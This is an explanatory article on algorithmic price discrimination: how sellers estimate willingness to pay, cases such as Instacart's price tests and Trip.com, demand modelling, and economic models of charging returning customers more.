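# Algorithmic price discrimination by willingness to pay: loyalty tiers, returning customers and device-based prices online

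## What it means to price by willingness to pay

Pricing by willingness to pay means charging each buyer, or each small group of buyers, according to an estimate of the most they would pay for an item. Sellers did this long before the internet, by haggling or by selling cheaper tickets to students. An online seller can do it with data such as a customer's past purchases, location or type of phone, so two people looking at the same item at the same moment can see different prices.

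In September 2025, volunteers using Instacart, an American grocery delivery and pickup service, all added a dozen Lucerne eggs from the same Safeway store in Washington, D.C., to their carts at the same time. They saw prices of $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, according to *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), which the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative produced with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. It is unclear whether these differences had anything to do with what each shopper would pay, and the answer depends on how we define the terms.

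### Willingness to pay and consumer surplus

A person's willingness to pay for an item is the highest price at which they would still buy it. It depends on their wealth, but also on how badly they need the item and what else they could buy instead. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission published a draft policy, *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Its hypothetical cases include a ride-hailing company that charges more to a user who has none of its competitors' apps installed, and a retailer that raises its website price for someone standing in the retailer's car park. These customers may not be rich, but they are less likely to go elsewhere.

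The office supplier Staples charged web visitors less if a rival had a shop within 20 miles of them, according to Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) in *Personalised Pricing*. Customers on lower incomes ended up paying more on average, which Staples had apparently not intended.

Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, added up over buyers. Someone who would have paid $100 and pays $60 has a surplus of $40. A uniform price is one price for every buyer at a given time and place.

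Suppose an item costs $20 to supply, ten buyers value it at $100, and twenty value it at $60. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, the best choice is either $60 or $100. A price between the two loses the twenty and earns less from the ten than $100 would, and a price below $60 earns less from the same thirty buyers than $60 would. At $100 the seller makes 10 × $80 = $800. At $60 everyone buys and the seller makes 30 × $40 = $1,200, so $60 is the best uniform price. The ten buyers who value the item at $100 then each get $40 more in value than they pay, or $400 in all. The other twenty gain nothing, because they pay exactly what the item is worth to them.

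Now let the seller tell the two groups apart and charge each its value. Profit rises to 10 × $80 + 20 × $40 = $1,600 and consumer surplus falls to zero. The same thirty people buy the same thirty items, so the whole effect is a transfer of $400 from the ten keen buyers to the seller. (That is a feature of these numbers. With others, a second price can bring in buyers whom the uniform price shut out.)

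| Prices | Items sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for all | 10 | $800 | $0 |
| $60 for all | 30 | $1,200 | $400 |
| $100 and $60 | 30 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $90 and $54 | 30 | $1,380 | $220 |

The last row is closer to what a real seller might try. Estimates are imperfect, and a price one dollar too high loses the whole sale, so a cautious seller charges less than the estimate, here 10% below each buyer's value. The ten keen buyers now pay $30 more than under the uniform price, and the other twenty pay $6 less. For this reason, *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), defines personalised pricing loosely, as a price that rises with the buyer's estimated willingness to pay but need not equal it.

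Gonzaga also describes an experiment by Vulkan and Shem-Tov, in which about 250 people played sellers competing for six fictional customers whose valuations were publicly known. The players could quote each customer a separate price, and they charged around 64% of the customer's valuation. This share did not change as the number of rivals rose from two to four. The players were members of the public with no pricing software, so the result is better evidence of how people set prices than of how an algorithm would.

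### Three degrees and three conditions

In economics, price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same item when the difference does not come from cost. Economists divide it into three degrees, a scheme that dates to Arthur Pigou's 1920 work.

- **First-degree** discrimination charges every buyer their full willingness to pay, as in the third row of the table. Nobody expects to meet it in practice, since it would take perfect knowledge of each buyer. Economists use it as a benchmark.
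- **Second-degree** discrimination offers everyone the same menu of versions or quantities and lets buyers sort themselves. Cinema popcorn that costs less per gram in the large box is an example. The seller needs no information about anyone.
- **Third-degree** discrimination sets different prices for groups that the seller can recognise, such as students or children.

In the worked example, third-degree pricing already gives the first-degree result, because everyone within a group has the same valuation. In real groups, valuations vary. Some students would pay far more than the single student price, and they keep the difference. A seller who can split students further, by neighbourhood or device, leaves them less of it. That is why Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe online pricing as third-degree discrimination that can shift towards the first degree.

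Loyalty schemes can belong to two of these categories at once. A card that makes the tenth coffee free is a quantity discount spread over time, so it is second-degree. If the seller also uses the card's purchase records to decide which customers get which offers, that targeting is third-degree.

Pricing by willingness to pay requires some market power, a way to tell buyers apart or make them sort themselves, and an obstacle to resale. Without all three, the seller cannot make the $1,600. If a rival sells the item for $25, nobody will pay $100. If the seller cannot tell buyers apart, all thirty will pose as $60 buyers. If resale is easy, a $60 buyer can resell the item for $80 to someone who faces a price of $100. Each of them is then $20 better off, and the seller loses a $100 sale.

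Plane tickets and hotel rooms meet the resale condition well because buyers usually cannot resell them. Durable goods like computers meet it poorly. Groceries are in between, because anyone could resell eggs but hardly anyone would bother for 80 cents. Gonzaga thinks that, of the three conditions, sellers' ability to measure what buyers would pay has changed most in recent years.

### Neighbouring practices

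A personalised price depends on data about the buyer, whether the seller sets it for one person or for a small group. Price discrimination is a slightly different idea. The popcorn menu is price discrimination even though it uses no data about the buyer, and an insurance premium can be personalised without being discriminatory in this sense. Several other practices look like personalised pricing to customers.

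**Dynamic prices** change with time, stock or demand, but are the same for everyone who looks at the same moment. They can be hard to tell from personalised prices, as when an air fare has gone up by the time a customer returns to it. The plane may have filled up, or the airline may have noticed the earlier visit and concluded that the customer was serious about buying. The customer cannot tell which by looking twice. The South China Morning Post reported on a traveller named Lan who posted online that she was not going because tickets were too expensive, and found five days later that her 1,200-yuan fare had dropped by more than half. She took it as a win over the algorithm, but it could also have been an ordinary fare change. To find out, she would have needed a second person to check the same flight at the same moment.

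**Price steering** means showing some customers more expensive items first while charging everyone the same price for each item. What counts as "the same item" therefore matters, as a well-known Chinese case illustrates. In July 2020 a customer surnamed Hu, a long-standing, high-tier member of the travel site Trip.com, booked a lake-view room at a Hilton for nearly 2,900 yuan. The hotel's invoice listed the room at just under 1,400 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026). In the South China Morning Post, Qu reported the first judgment as a finding of price discrimination, and people often cite it that way.

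The appeal court upheld the judgment in January 2022, and Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) describes it as a fraud case in which the company had not told Hu that a third-party agent was selling the room. If that agent charged every customer 2,900 yuan, the price was high and its source was concealed, but it did not depend on who the customer was. If the site showed some customers the agent's offer and others a cheaper one, the room effectively had two prices, even though each offer had only one. That is price discrimination if the product is the room, and steering if the product is the individual offer.

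Cost-based differences are clearest in insurance and credit. A riskier driver costs more to insure, so charging that driver a higher premium is not price discrimination. In *The regulation of personalised pricing in the digital era*, Bourreau and de Streel (2018) include in their definition the requirement that the price difference not reflect a difference in cost. But a single premium can contain both kinds of difference. HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* describes insurers that charged long-standing customers more at renewal although their risk had not increased. That extra charge did not reflect a cost, but a customer who sees only the total premium cannot separate it from the part that covers risk.

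In a **price test**, a seller shows different prices to different people to see how they react. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners recruited 437 shoppers, analysed the 193 usable submissions, and found more than one price for 74% of the items they checked on Instacart. They also looked at whether age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart predicted who paid more, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. Instacart said the tests were random and used no personal demographic data, according to Engadget's *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items*.

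The two accounts are consistent, but the researchers did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, so they could not check whether earlier purchases affected the price of the eggs. On this evidence, the eggs were probably part of a price test. The programme was still meant to help retailers learn what prices customers were willing to pay, as Fortune (2025) reported when Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the programme. A seller can use that knowledge to choose a better uniform price or to start charging customers different prices.

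An older incident is harder to classify as pricing by willingness to pay. In 2000, Amazon customers noticed that DVD prices dropped when they deleted their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser. Amazon said it had been testing prices at random and refunded those who had overpaid. A random test that used cookies to remember each visitor's price would also change prices after a deletion, but it should have raised them about as often as it lowered them, and customers complained about drops. A handful of complaints can't settle whether the test was random, because customers whose price rose after deleting a cookie had less reason to report it.

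### The forms a personal price takes

What a customer pays depends on more than the price on the product page. In the worked example, the seller could list the item at $100 for everybody and email a $40 coupon to the twenty buyers who value it at $60. Every screenshot of the page would show $100, but the outcome would be the same as in the table's third row.

Guo Ru, a product manager at a large Chinese internet company, told Sixth Tone that now that China has tightened its rules, she expects platforms to offer new users large coupons and existing users small ones. Different list prices are easy to document with screenshots, but different coupons are not.

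Sellers can also vary what customers pay through delivery fees. Chen's *Big Data Swindling*, a dictionary entry for the China Media Project, describes how in December 2020 a blogger who used the name "Drifting Priest" accused the Chinese delivery platform Meituan of charging existing customers higher delivery fees than new ones. Customers who compared only meal prices would not have noticed such a difference. Member rates are another way to charge customers different prices. A supermarket that gives every cardholder the same discount has two prices, one with the card and one without, but a supermarket that picks discounts for each cardholder may have thousands, and customers rarely see one another's.

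The word "discount" does not help much either. The FTC's draft describes a customer who believes a personalised price rewards past purchases when it is a higher price that reflects their disposable income.

An identical list price does not prove equal treatment, which limits what outside tests can show. Gonzaga describes a 2014 study in which researchers at Northeastern University looked for personalisation on 16 shopping and travel sites and found it on nine. They did not count coupons or discounts. The other seven sites may have treated everyone alike, or may have varied something the researchers did not measure. The relevant comparison is between the final amounts people pay, including fees and after coupons.

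### What people call it

Economists call the practice "price discrimination" and mean no accusation by it. Regulators outside the US have mostly called it "personalised pricing". American campaigners and lawmakers usually call it "surveillance pricing", as did the FTC when it opened a study of the practice in July 2024. Two commissioners voted for the study but objected to that label. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it "an unfortunate exercise in question begging", and Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, asked for neutral terms.

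By August 2026 Ferguson was chairman and the FTC's draft policy used "personalized pricing" throughout. Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing ‘Personalized Pricing’* noted that CBS News, PBS and Consumer Reports used the new term that week, although senators from both parties had used "surveillance pricing" at a hearing earlier in the month. Novak (2026), in *What’s the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats the two terms as a friendlier and a less friendly name for the same practice.

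Definitions of personalised pricing vary. Antonie, Bruno and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing*, found no established definition. When the FTC announced its draft, it described personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices by what a company believes an individual will spend, which excludes a premium that reflects only risk. But Ferguson's 2024 statement counted insurance and credit as long-standing examples of the practice.

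"Algorithmic pricing" is an even looser term. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) define it in *Algorithmic Pricing* as the use of programs to automate price setting. This includes an algorithm that updates a single price for all customers every ten minutes without using personal data.

The Chinese phrase is 大数据杀熟 (*dà shùjù shā shú*). Chen translates it literally as using big data to "kill" existing customers, and also gives "big data swindling" and "big data backstabbing". It caught on in 2018 and made a list of that year's ten most popular new terms. In a China Youth Daily survey of 2,008 people the same year, 51.3% said it had happened to them. This measures suspicion, since few customers can see what others pay. The phrase is narrower than the English ones because it refers to a seller overcharging people who already trust it. It would not cover the Staples prices, which depended on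 the distance to a rival's shop.

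## How an algorithm estimates willingness to pay

A seller cannot observe willingness to pay, only whether a particular visitor bought at a particular price. A pricing algorithm uses many such records to predict how the next visitor will respond to a price. In outline, the software links the visit to a profile, estimates the chance of a sale at each possible price, and picks the most profitable price that the managers' rules allow. The seller then shows that price in some form and adds the result to its records.

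### Building the profile

Much of what is public about the data comes from an FTC study of companies that sell pricing tools to other companies. The FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings in January 2025, after they reviewed documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and the software firms PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics. Together these companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, hardware stores, car rental firms and online casinos.

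A profile needs an identifier, such as a cookie or the email address a shopper enters at checkout. The tools can then combine the shop's own records with data from loyalty programmes, booking systems, customer support and data brokers. The profile keeps growing and can cover several devices, so what somebody taps on a shop kiosk can affect the promotions they receive in an app weeks later.

| Input | What the seller can record | What it might infer |
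|---|---|---|
| Purchase history | Price bracket of past purchases, use of coupons | Whether the customer looks for bargains |
| Browsing | Scrolling, items left in the cart, sorting from lowest to highest price | Intention to buy, tightness of budget |
| Location | IP address, shipping address | Which shops are nearby |
| Device | Device type, browser, language setting | Which products may interest the customer |
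| Loyalty status | How often and how much the customer buys | Whether they would buy without a discount |
| Time since last purchase or visit | Dates of past activity | Whether the customer is drifting away |

The right-hand column mostly describes what the tools could do. The staff wrote that the documents did not fully explain how the tools derive their inferences, and the staff's examples were hypothetical. In one example, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers.

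Several of the companies said their tools raise revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1–4%. These are vendors' figures for their own products, and they also cover tools that set one price for a whole group of stores, so they don't measure what personalisation adds. Some of the companies objected to their tools being called surveillance pricing. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings, and Ferguson, who voted against, thought the staff should have finished the study first. The findings are good evidence of what data the tools can take in, but they don't show what any shopper paid.

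A lot of pricing software uses little or no customer data. Spann and colleagues surveyed 71 pricing managers and found that the most common inputs to their algorithms were costs (76%) and past revenue or profit (73%). Just over half used past consumer behaviour. Most of the managers worked for large firms that made less than a quarter of their sales online, so online shops may well differ.

### From a profile to a chance of buying

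The next step is a demand model, which estimates the chance that a customer with a given profile buys at a given price. A common choice is the logit model. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used it to study prices at the recruiting site ZipRecruiter, whose paying customers are employers. For a customer who sees the price *p*:

chance of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × *p* − *a*))

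Here *a* measures how attractive the item is to this customer apart from its price, and *b* measures how strongly the price puts them off. The model calculates both coefficients for each customer from their profile by adding up a weight for each feature, such as the employer's location or the type of job it wants to fill. Two customers with the same profile therefore get the same coefficients, even if they differ in ways the profile doesn't record.

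The chance of buying is one half when the price equals *a* / *b*, so that ratio is the model's median estimate of willingness to pay. When *b* is small, the chance of buying falls only slowly as the price rises. This can mean that price matters little to the customer, or that the seller knows little about what they would pay because the profile leaves out things that affect it.

A model with many features can fit chance patterns in the data. Dubé and Misra had 266 weights to estimate and fewer than 8,000 customers, so they used the lasso, a method that penalises large weights and sets weak ones to zero. They also refitted the model 100 times on randomly reweighted data to see how much the estimates varied, and chose prices that did well on average across those versions.

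### Choosing the price

Suppose the seller raises a price by one dollar. If the customer still buys, the seller earns a dollar more, and if the rise puts the customer off, the seller loses the whole margin. The most profitable price is the one at which these two effects balance:

(price − cost) / price = 1 / size of the elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage change in the chance of buying when the price rises by 1%. In the logit model its size is *b* × *p* × (1 − chance of buying). If a customer's elasticity is 2 at some price, that price is the most profitable one to charge them when half of it is margin. The most profitable margin is higher for customers with a lower elasticity.

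For example, an item might cost $20 to supply and have two potential customers, Ben and Ana. Ben always sorts by price and uses coupons, and the model estimates *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.05 for him. Ana does neither, and her estimates are *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.025.

| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying at $40 | 73% | 62% |
| Chance of buying at $60 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of buying at $80 | 27% | 38% |
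| Size of elasticity at $60 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Most profitable price | $60 | $83 |
| Chance of buying at that price | 50% | 36% |
| Expected profit at that price | $20.00 | $22.69 |

For Ben, $60 satisfies the condition because two-thirds of the price is margin and 1 / 1.5 is also two-thirds. Ana's elasticity at $60 is below one, so raising the price would increase revenue despite the lost sales. The condition holds for her at about $83. At these two prices, the seller expects to make $42.69 from the pair, about 4% more than the $40.88 it would expect at the best uniform price, $67.

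The model's middle estimate of willingness to pay is $60 for both customers. Ana is charged more because her likelihood of buying falls more slowly as the price rises, not because the seller has found that she values the item more.

### Why sellers randomise prices

If the seller had always charged $60, it could not have used its records to tell Ana and Ben apart, because each of them buys half the time at that price and they differ only at other prices.

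Past price changes can mislead the seller even more than a constant price. A hotel might charge $80 on quiet nights, when 40 of 100 enquirers book, and $120 during a festival, when 70 of 100 do. A model fitted only to prices and bookings will show that people book more when the price is higher. But the festival raised both the price and the booking rate, and at $80 perhaps 85 of 100 enquirers would have booked on festival nights. Economists call this problem price endogeneity. Personalised discounts also cause it. If a shop sends coupons to the customers least likely to buy, its records will show that people offered low prices seldom buy.

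A seller can separate the effect of price from the effects of season and customer differences by setting prices at random. At ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra randomly offered each new customer one of ten monthly prices, so any systematic difference in how many customers bought came from the price.

Randomising prices lowers expected profit. In the example, charging Ben $83 as a test reduces the expected profit from him from $20 to about $15. Randomising also can't reveal one person's demand curve, because a customer who gets several prices for the same thing will notice and react. The seller has to compare groups of similar customers who saw different prices, so the "personal" coefficients are estimates for people who resemble the customer in the data.

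A seller may not need to test many prices. In *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with a social media platform that had randomly offered users no reward or one of four payments for posting videos. They hid the results for one payment level at a time and used a neural network to predict them from the rest. The predictions were off by 2.25% on average, against 7% to 44% for other methods. The experiment tested rewards rather than prices, and the 2.25% error is for the average effect on users, which is easier to predict than the response of a small group.

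### What browsing data added in the Netflix study

Shiller (2020), in the *International Economic Review*, estimated how much more Netflix could have earned by personalising its subscription prices. Simulated prices that used data on people's web browsing would have raised profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for prices that used only demographic data, such as age, income and household size.

An earlier version, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), describes the method in detail. The data are from 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and cover 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. For most users the data did not show whether they subscribed, so Shiller counted them as subscribers if they viewed more than two pages per visit on Netflix's site. This made 15.75% of households subscribers, close to the 16.7% implied by Netflix's own figures.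 Shiller then used machine learning to estimate each user's chance of subscribing. Frequent visits to film sites like IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes raised the estimate, as did visits to Amazon and Wikipedia.

Netflix's prices did not vary over time in these data, so the data could not directly show how people would respond to other prices. Without an experiment to measure this, Shiller assumed that Netflix, which put roughly the same percentage markup on every plan, had chosen the most profitable markup of that kind. Given the prices and costs, the condition for maximum profit then implies how strongly people respond to price. The assumption is wrong if Netflix was keeping prices below the most profitable level in order to grow. Shiller checked this by supposing that the best prices were double the actual ones, and the percentage gain from personalising was about the same.

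In the 2016 version, the 14.55% gain in profit was worth around $9.5 million, or 1% of revenue, because Netflix's profit after fixed costs was then about $65 million on revenue of nearly $1 billion. But the customer with the highest estimated value would have paid about 63% more than the ordinary price, and the median customer 4% less. The gap between the gains from browsing data and from demographics is probably more reliable than the size of either gain, because both rest on the same assumptions about costs and markups.

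### What a conversation gives away

Browsing is indirect evidence of what a shopper will pay, and shoppers who ask a chatbot to buy for them may reveal much more about themselves. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one language model shop for headphones for an imaginary customer while another played the shop assistant. The shopping model's instructions described the customer, for example as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but gave no budget. The researchers had privately assigned each description a willingness to pay between $50 and $500. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

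The estimates rose one dollar for every dollar of the assigned value, and the average error was $48. When the shopper instead had a budget in dollars and orders to keep it secret, the estimates rose only 21 cents per dollar. After everything that identified the customer, such as their occupation or possessions, was deleted from the conversation, the estimates still rose 93 cents per dollar, because the shopper's questions were enough to indicate the customer's willingness to pay.

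The experiment had no real customers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played all three parts, so the result may partly measure how consistent one model is about what a graduate student can afford. The model's errors were also large at the low end, where its estimates for the student averaged $88, against an assigned value of $50. A shop with real transcripts and sales could test whether the method works on people, but Alavi and Nozari did not have such data.

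A seller can find out what a buyer will pay by bargaining, without a profile of the buyer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a benchmark in which language models haggle over items. In it, the best sellers opened far above cost and lowered their prices gradually over several rounds. Buyers paid different prices depending on how firmly they resisted, and nearly all the possible deals still went through. Buyers who conceded quickly did worst.

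### Limits, delivery and feedback

Firms usually limit the prices an algorithm can set. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of gift shops in zoos and museums that used software to set prices on electronic shelf labels. Its managers set minimum and maximum prices, limited the number of changes per week, and capped the price gap between similar products. Without the cap on price gaps, the software might have priced a toy raccoon at $10 and a toy penguin at $90. Everyone in the shop saw the same prices, but a firm can apply the same kinds of limits to personalised prices.

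Price limits also protect against a model's guesses about untested prices. The highest price in the ZipRecruiter experiment was $399 a month, but the model recommended more than that for about a quarter of customers, and more than $1,000 for some. The company's managers said they were unlikely to go above $499, partly because the data did not cover such high prices and partly because they feared annoying customers.

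The seller then has to deliver the price, which it can do through the listed price, a coupon or a fee. *Discreet Personalized Pricing* (Shiller, 2022) describes a less visible method. The seller adjusts its public price to suit a customer who has just arrived, then leaves it unchanged for a while. Anyone else who checks during that time sees the same price, so it looks like ordinary dynamic pricing. Shiller thinks this can happen unintentionally when a firm feeds customer data into software that updates prices automatically. The method works best for items that few people look at, because otherwise the next visitor gets a price set for someone else.

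Finally, the seller adds the result to its data. It learns as much from a refusal as from a sale, but only about the price the customer saw. If it always charges people like Ana $83, it will never find out whether their response to $60 has changed. So a seller that wants to keep learning has to continue to vary some prices at random.

### Where the estimates go wrong

In its 2026 draft policy, the FTC accepts that real systems will be imperfect both at identifying customers and at estimating what they would pay. In the example, a seller that mixes up Ana and Ben loses $2.69 by charging Ana too little and about $4.85 by charging Ben too much. Once it mislabels about one customer in four, it would earn more by charging everyone $67. If Ana and Ben share a login, the seller sees a single customer who sometimes cares about price and sometimes doesn't, and its most profitable price is again $67.

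Customers also adjust their behaviour to the prices they expect. Someone who would pay $100 but expects a sale next week will refuse $83, leaving the same record as someone who would never pay more than $70. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) examines how such waiting biases software that learns from customers' choices. The bias can grow over time, since a seller that cuts the price after refusals teaches customers to refuse. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) argues that buyers who know that a seller is tracking them can exploit any pricing algorithm that learns in this way. This is easier when other customers are naive, because the seller can't tell a tactical refusal from an honest one.

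Urgency can lead an algorithm to overestimate what a customer will usually pay. In an interview for *Buyer beware* (Cardillo, 2025), Shiller suggested that an algorithm might charge more to a poor single mother with two jobs because she has no time to compare prices. Her willingness to pay at that shop really is higher, but only because she is short of time that week, so the estimate will be too high when she next has a free evening. In a similar hypothetical example from FTC staff, a shop infers that a parent who chose fast delivery for baby formula is rushed and will pay more.

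How easily customers can fool the system depends on the data it uses. *SALE* (2026) separates features that a seller can verify from those that buyers report themselves, and uses the verified ones to learn what buyers will pay. ZipRecruiter's customers reported their own details, but Dubé and Misra saw little reason for them to lie, because the site used the same answers to find them suitable job applicants. Shiller makes a similar point about browsing data: hardly anyone would stop visiting Wikipedia to get a cheaper DVD subscription. An abandoned cart is much easier to fake, because a customer only has to leave an item in the cart for a few days and see whether a coupon arrives.

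## Why returning customers can be charged more

When someone buys an item for $60, the seller learns that they value it at $60 or more. The seller has no such evidence about a visitor who has never bought. Returning customers may also have a saved address and card, or recommendations based on earlier orders, which they would lose by going elsewhere. Economists call the money, time or trouble of moving to another seller a switching cost. Some customers stop comparing prices once they find a shop they like.

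A seller has several reasons to charge existing customers more than new ones for the same item, a difference called the returning-customer premium. Whether the premium raises profit depends largely on whether customers expect it and whether a rival is trying to win them.

### One seller, two visits

Suppose each customer visits a single seller twice. Half the customers value the item at $100 on each visit, the other half value it at $60, and the item costs nothing to supply. If the seller charges everyone $60 both times, it earns $120 per customer. If it charges $100 both times, only half the customers buy, and it earns an average of $100 per customer.

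Now suppose the seller keeps purchase records and customers don't expect it to use them. It charges $100 on the first visit. Anyone who buys must be willing to pay $100, so on the second visit it charges them $100 again and offers $60 to those who refused. Half the customers pay $200 in total and half pay $60, an average of $130 per customer.

The $100 customers lose $80 each compared with the uniform price of $60. The $60 customers neither gain nor lose, but they now buy once instead of twice. On average, customers lose $40 each, while the seller gains only $10 per customer. The $30 difference is the value of the first purchases that half the customers no longer make.

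The result depends on the mix of customers. If fewer than about 43% value the item at $100, the seller earns more by charging everyone $60. If more than 60% do, the seller would charge everyone $100 even without purchase records, and the records only let it sell to some people who would not pay that price.

### When customers see it coming

A $100 customer who knows the rule will refuse on the first visit, because buying at $100 would give them no surplus and refusing gets them the item for $60 next time, a gain of $40. If every $100 customer does this, everyone buys once at $60, and the seller earns half of what it would have earned with the uniform price.

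These customers will buy twice only if the seller leaves them the $40 they could get by holding back. Two purchases are worth $200 to them, so the seller can collect at most $160, for instance by promising to charge $100 first and $60 afterwards. With $160 from half the customers and $60 from the rest, the seller earns an average of $110 per customer.

That is exactly halfway between the $100 and $120 that the two uniform prices earn. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2005) shows that the same holds for any pair of values and any mix of customers, so the better uniform price always earns at least as much. The economist Nancy Stokey published the classic form of this result in 1979.

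If only some customers have foresight, the seller earns more than if all did and less than if none did. In the example, using purchase records earns more than a uniform price only if more than six in seven customers lack foresight. This is a demanding condition, but Acquisti and Varian point out that customers may also accept the higher price because avoiding it is too much trouble. Those who value an item highly may also have the least time, and a seller can design its site to make hiding a purchase history harder.

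The $110 plan works only if customers trust the seller to stick to it. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) analyses the case where the seller cannot make a binding promise. Suppose customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and they care almost as much about the next purchase as about this one. A seller that doesn't recognise its customers charges $50 each time and earns $50 per customer over the two visits.

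A seller that recognises returning customers starts at about $30, then charges them $60 and everyone else $30. It has to start low because customers know that buying now means a high price later. The seller earns only about $45 per customer, and customers are on average about $7.50 better off than if it did not recognise them. The seller would prefer to promise everyone the same price, but once it has the records it is tempted to use them.

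*Price Cycles in Markets with Customer Recognition* (Villas-Boas, 2004) extends this to a seller that stays in business while new customers keep arriving. The seller recognises past buyers but can't tell a new arrival from someone who saw the last price and didn't buy. Its price for new customers then goes up and down. After a high price, many people are still waiting, so the seller cuts the price to sell to them. Once they have bought, it raises the price again for the next arrivals. If the next period counts for 40% as much as the present one, new customers pay about $47 and $38 in turn, while returning customers pay $50 and $52. Here too, the seller would earn more if it could not recognise anyone.

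Customers' foresight matters more in longer relationships. If the seller can't promise its future prices, a customer willing to pay $100 who accepts any price above $60 reveals this and never gets a bargain again. They gain less than $40 from that purchase, whereas refusing could bring them $40 on every later visit. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a result by Hart and Tirole (1988) that the seller ends up charging everyone $60 if the next period counts for more than half as much as the present one and the relationship is long enough.

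### When the second purchase is worth more

Given these results, it is odd that companies spend so much on recording what people buy. Acquisti and Varian's main explanation is that sellers can use the records to improve their service, for example with faster checkout or better recommendations. A new customer can't have these yet, and an old customer who poses as a new one gives them up.

Suppose such services make the second purchase worth $140 to the $100 customers and still $60 to the others. The best uniform policy still earns $120 per customer, but the seller can now earn $130 in either of two ways, even from customers with foresight.

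| | First visit | Bought last time | Refused last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low introductory price | $60 | $140 | $60 |
| High first price | $100 | $100 | $60 |

Both plans collect $200 from the keen customers and $60 from the rest. The plan with the low introductory price charges returning customers a large premium, which fails if they can easily pose as new. A keen customer could delete their cookies and buy twice at $60, for a surplus of $80 instead of $40. If posing as new is easy, the seller has to use the high first price, and the only people who pay less are those who looked and didn't buy, as with the coupon sent after someone abandons a cart.

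The service must also be worth more to the keen customers than to the others. If it added $40 to the value of the second purchase for everyone, the seller would earn more by selling to everyone on both visits.

### Two sellers competing for each other's customers

When sellers compete, a past purchase shows which seller a customer prefers. *Customer Poaching and Brand Switching* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 2000) models two sellers who each recognise their own customers and try to lure away the other's. Customers' tastes are fixed and spread evenly along a line of length 1, with seller A at one end and seller B at the other. Buying from a seller at distance *x* lowers the customer's satisfaction by *t* × *x*, so *t* measures how strong tastes are. Supplying the item costs nothing, and everyone buys once in each of two periods and cares equally about both.

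If sellers can't use purchase records, both charge *t* in each period. With records, the second period works as follows. Consider the half of customers who bought from A. A now charges them *a*, and B offers them a special price *b*. They stay with A if

*a* + *t* × *x* < *b* + *t* × (1 − *x*)

So A keeps those with *x* below 1/2 + (*b* − *a*) / (2*t*), and B wins the others in A's half, a share of (*a* − *b*) / (2*t*) of all customers. Multiplying each seller's price by its sales and finding the maximum gives

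*a* = (*t* + *b*) / 2 and *b* = *a* / 2

The solution is *a* = 2*t*/3 and *b* = *t*/3. A keeps the customers up to *x* = 1/3 and loses those between 1/3 and 1/2. The same happens on B's side, so a third of all customers switch.

Loyal customers pay more than newcomers because their first purchase showed that they prefer this seller, so a rival has to undercut its price to win any of them. They still pay less than the uniform price, *t*, because the rival can now offer a low price to them alone. Under uniform pricing, the rival was reluctant to cut its price because it would also have earned less from its own customers. Each seller now has to charge its loyal customers less to keep them.

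First-period prices rise to 4*t*/3. The customers A could attract with a price cut are the least attached to A and expect to switch to B later. If A wins more of them, its customers become easier to poach, so B has less reason to offer them a very low price. Because customers anticipate this, A's price cut brings in only three-quarters as many of them as it would under uniform pricing. This weaker response to price leads both sellers to charge more.

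With *t* = $30, the uniform price is $30. Under purchase-history pricing, everyone pays $40 at first, then loyal customers pay $20 and switchers $10. Loyal customers pay $60 in total, the same as under uniform pricing. Switchers pay $50, but the second seller's product suits them less, a loss worth $5 on average. Averaged over all customers, consumers gain *t*/18 (about $1.67) each, and the sellers' combined profit falls by *t*/9 (about $3.33) per customer. The difference is lost because a third of customers end up with a product they like less.

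Sellers can limit poaching by selling long-term contracts. Fudenberg and Tirole find that in equilibrium the quarter of customers with the strongest preferences sign up for both periods, and the share who switch falls from a third to a quarter. The contracts leave consumers better off and sellers worse off.

### Switching costs and inattention

In Yongmin Chen's 1997 model, which Fudenberg and Villas-Boas summarise, two sellers offer identical products, but after the first purchase each customer faces a switching cost that only they know. Suppose these switching costs are spread evenly between $0 and $30, and supplying the item costs $20. For comparison, the first row of the table uses the poaching model, where switching is free, with *t* = $30 and the same $20 supply cost.

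| Reason customers stay | First purchase | Second, same seller | Second, other seller | Share who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | $60 | $40 | $30 | One third |
| Switching costs | $10 | $40 | $30 | One third |

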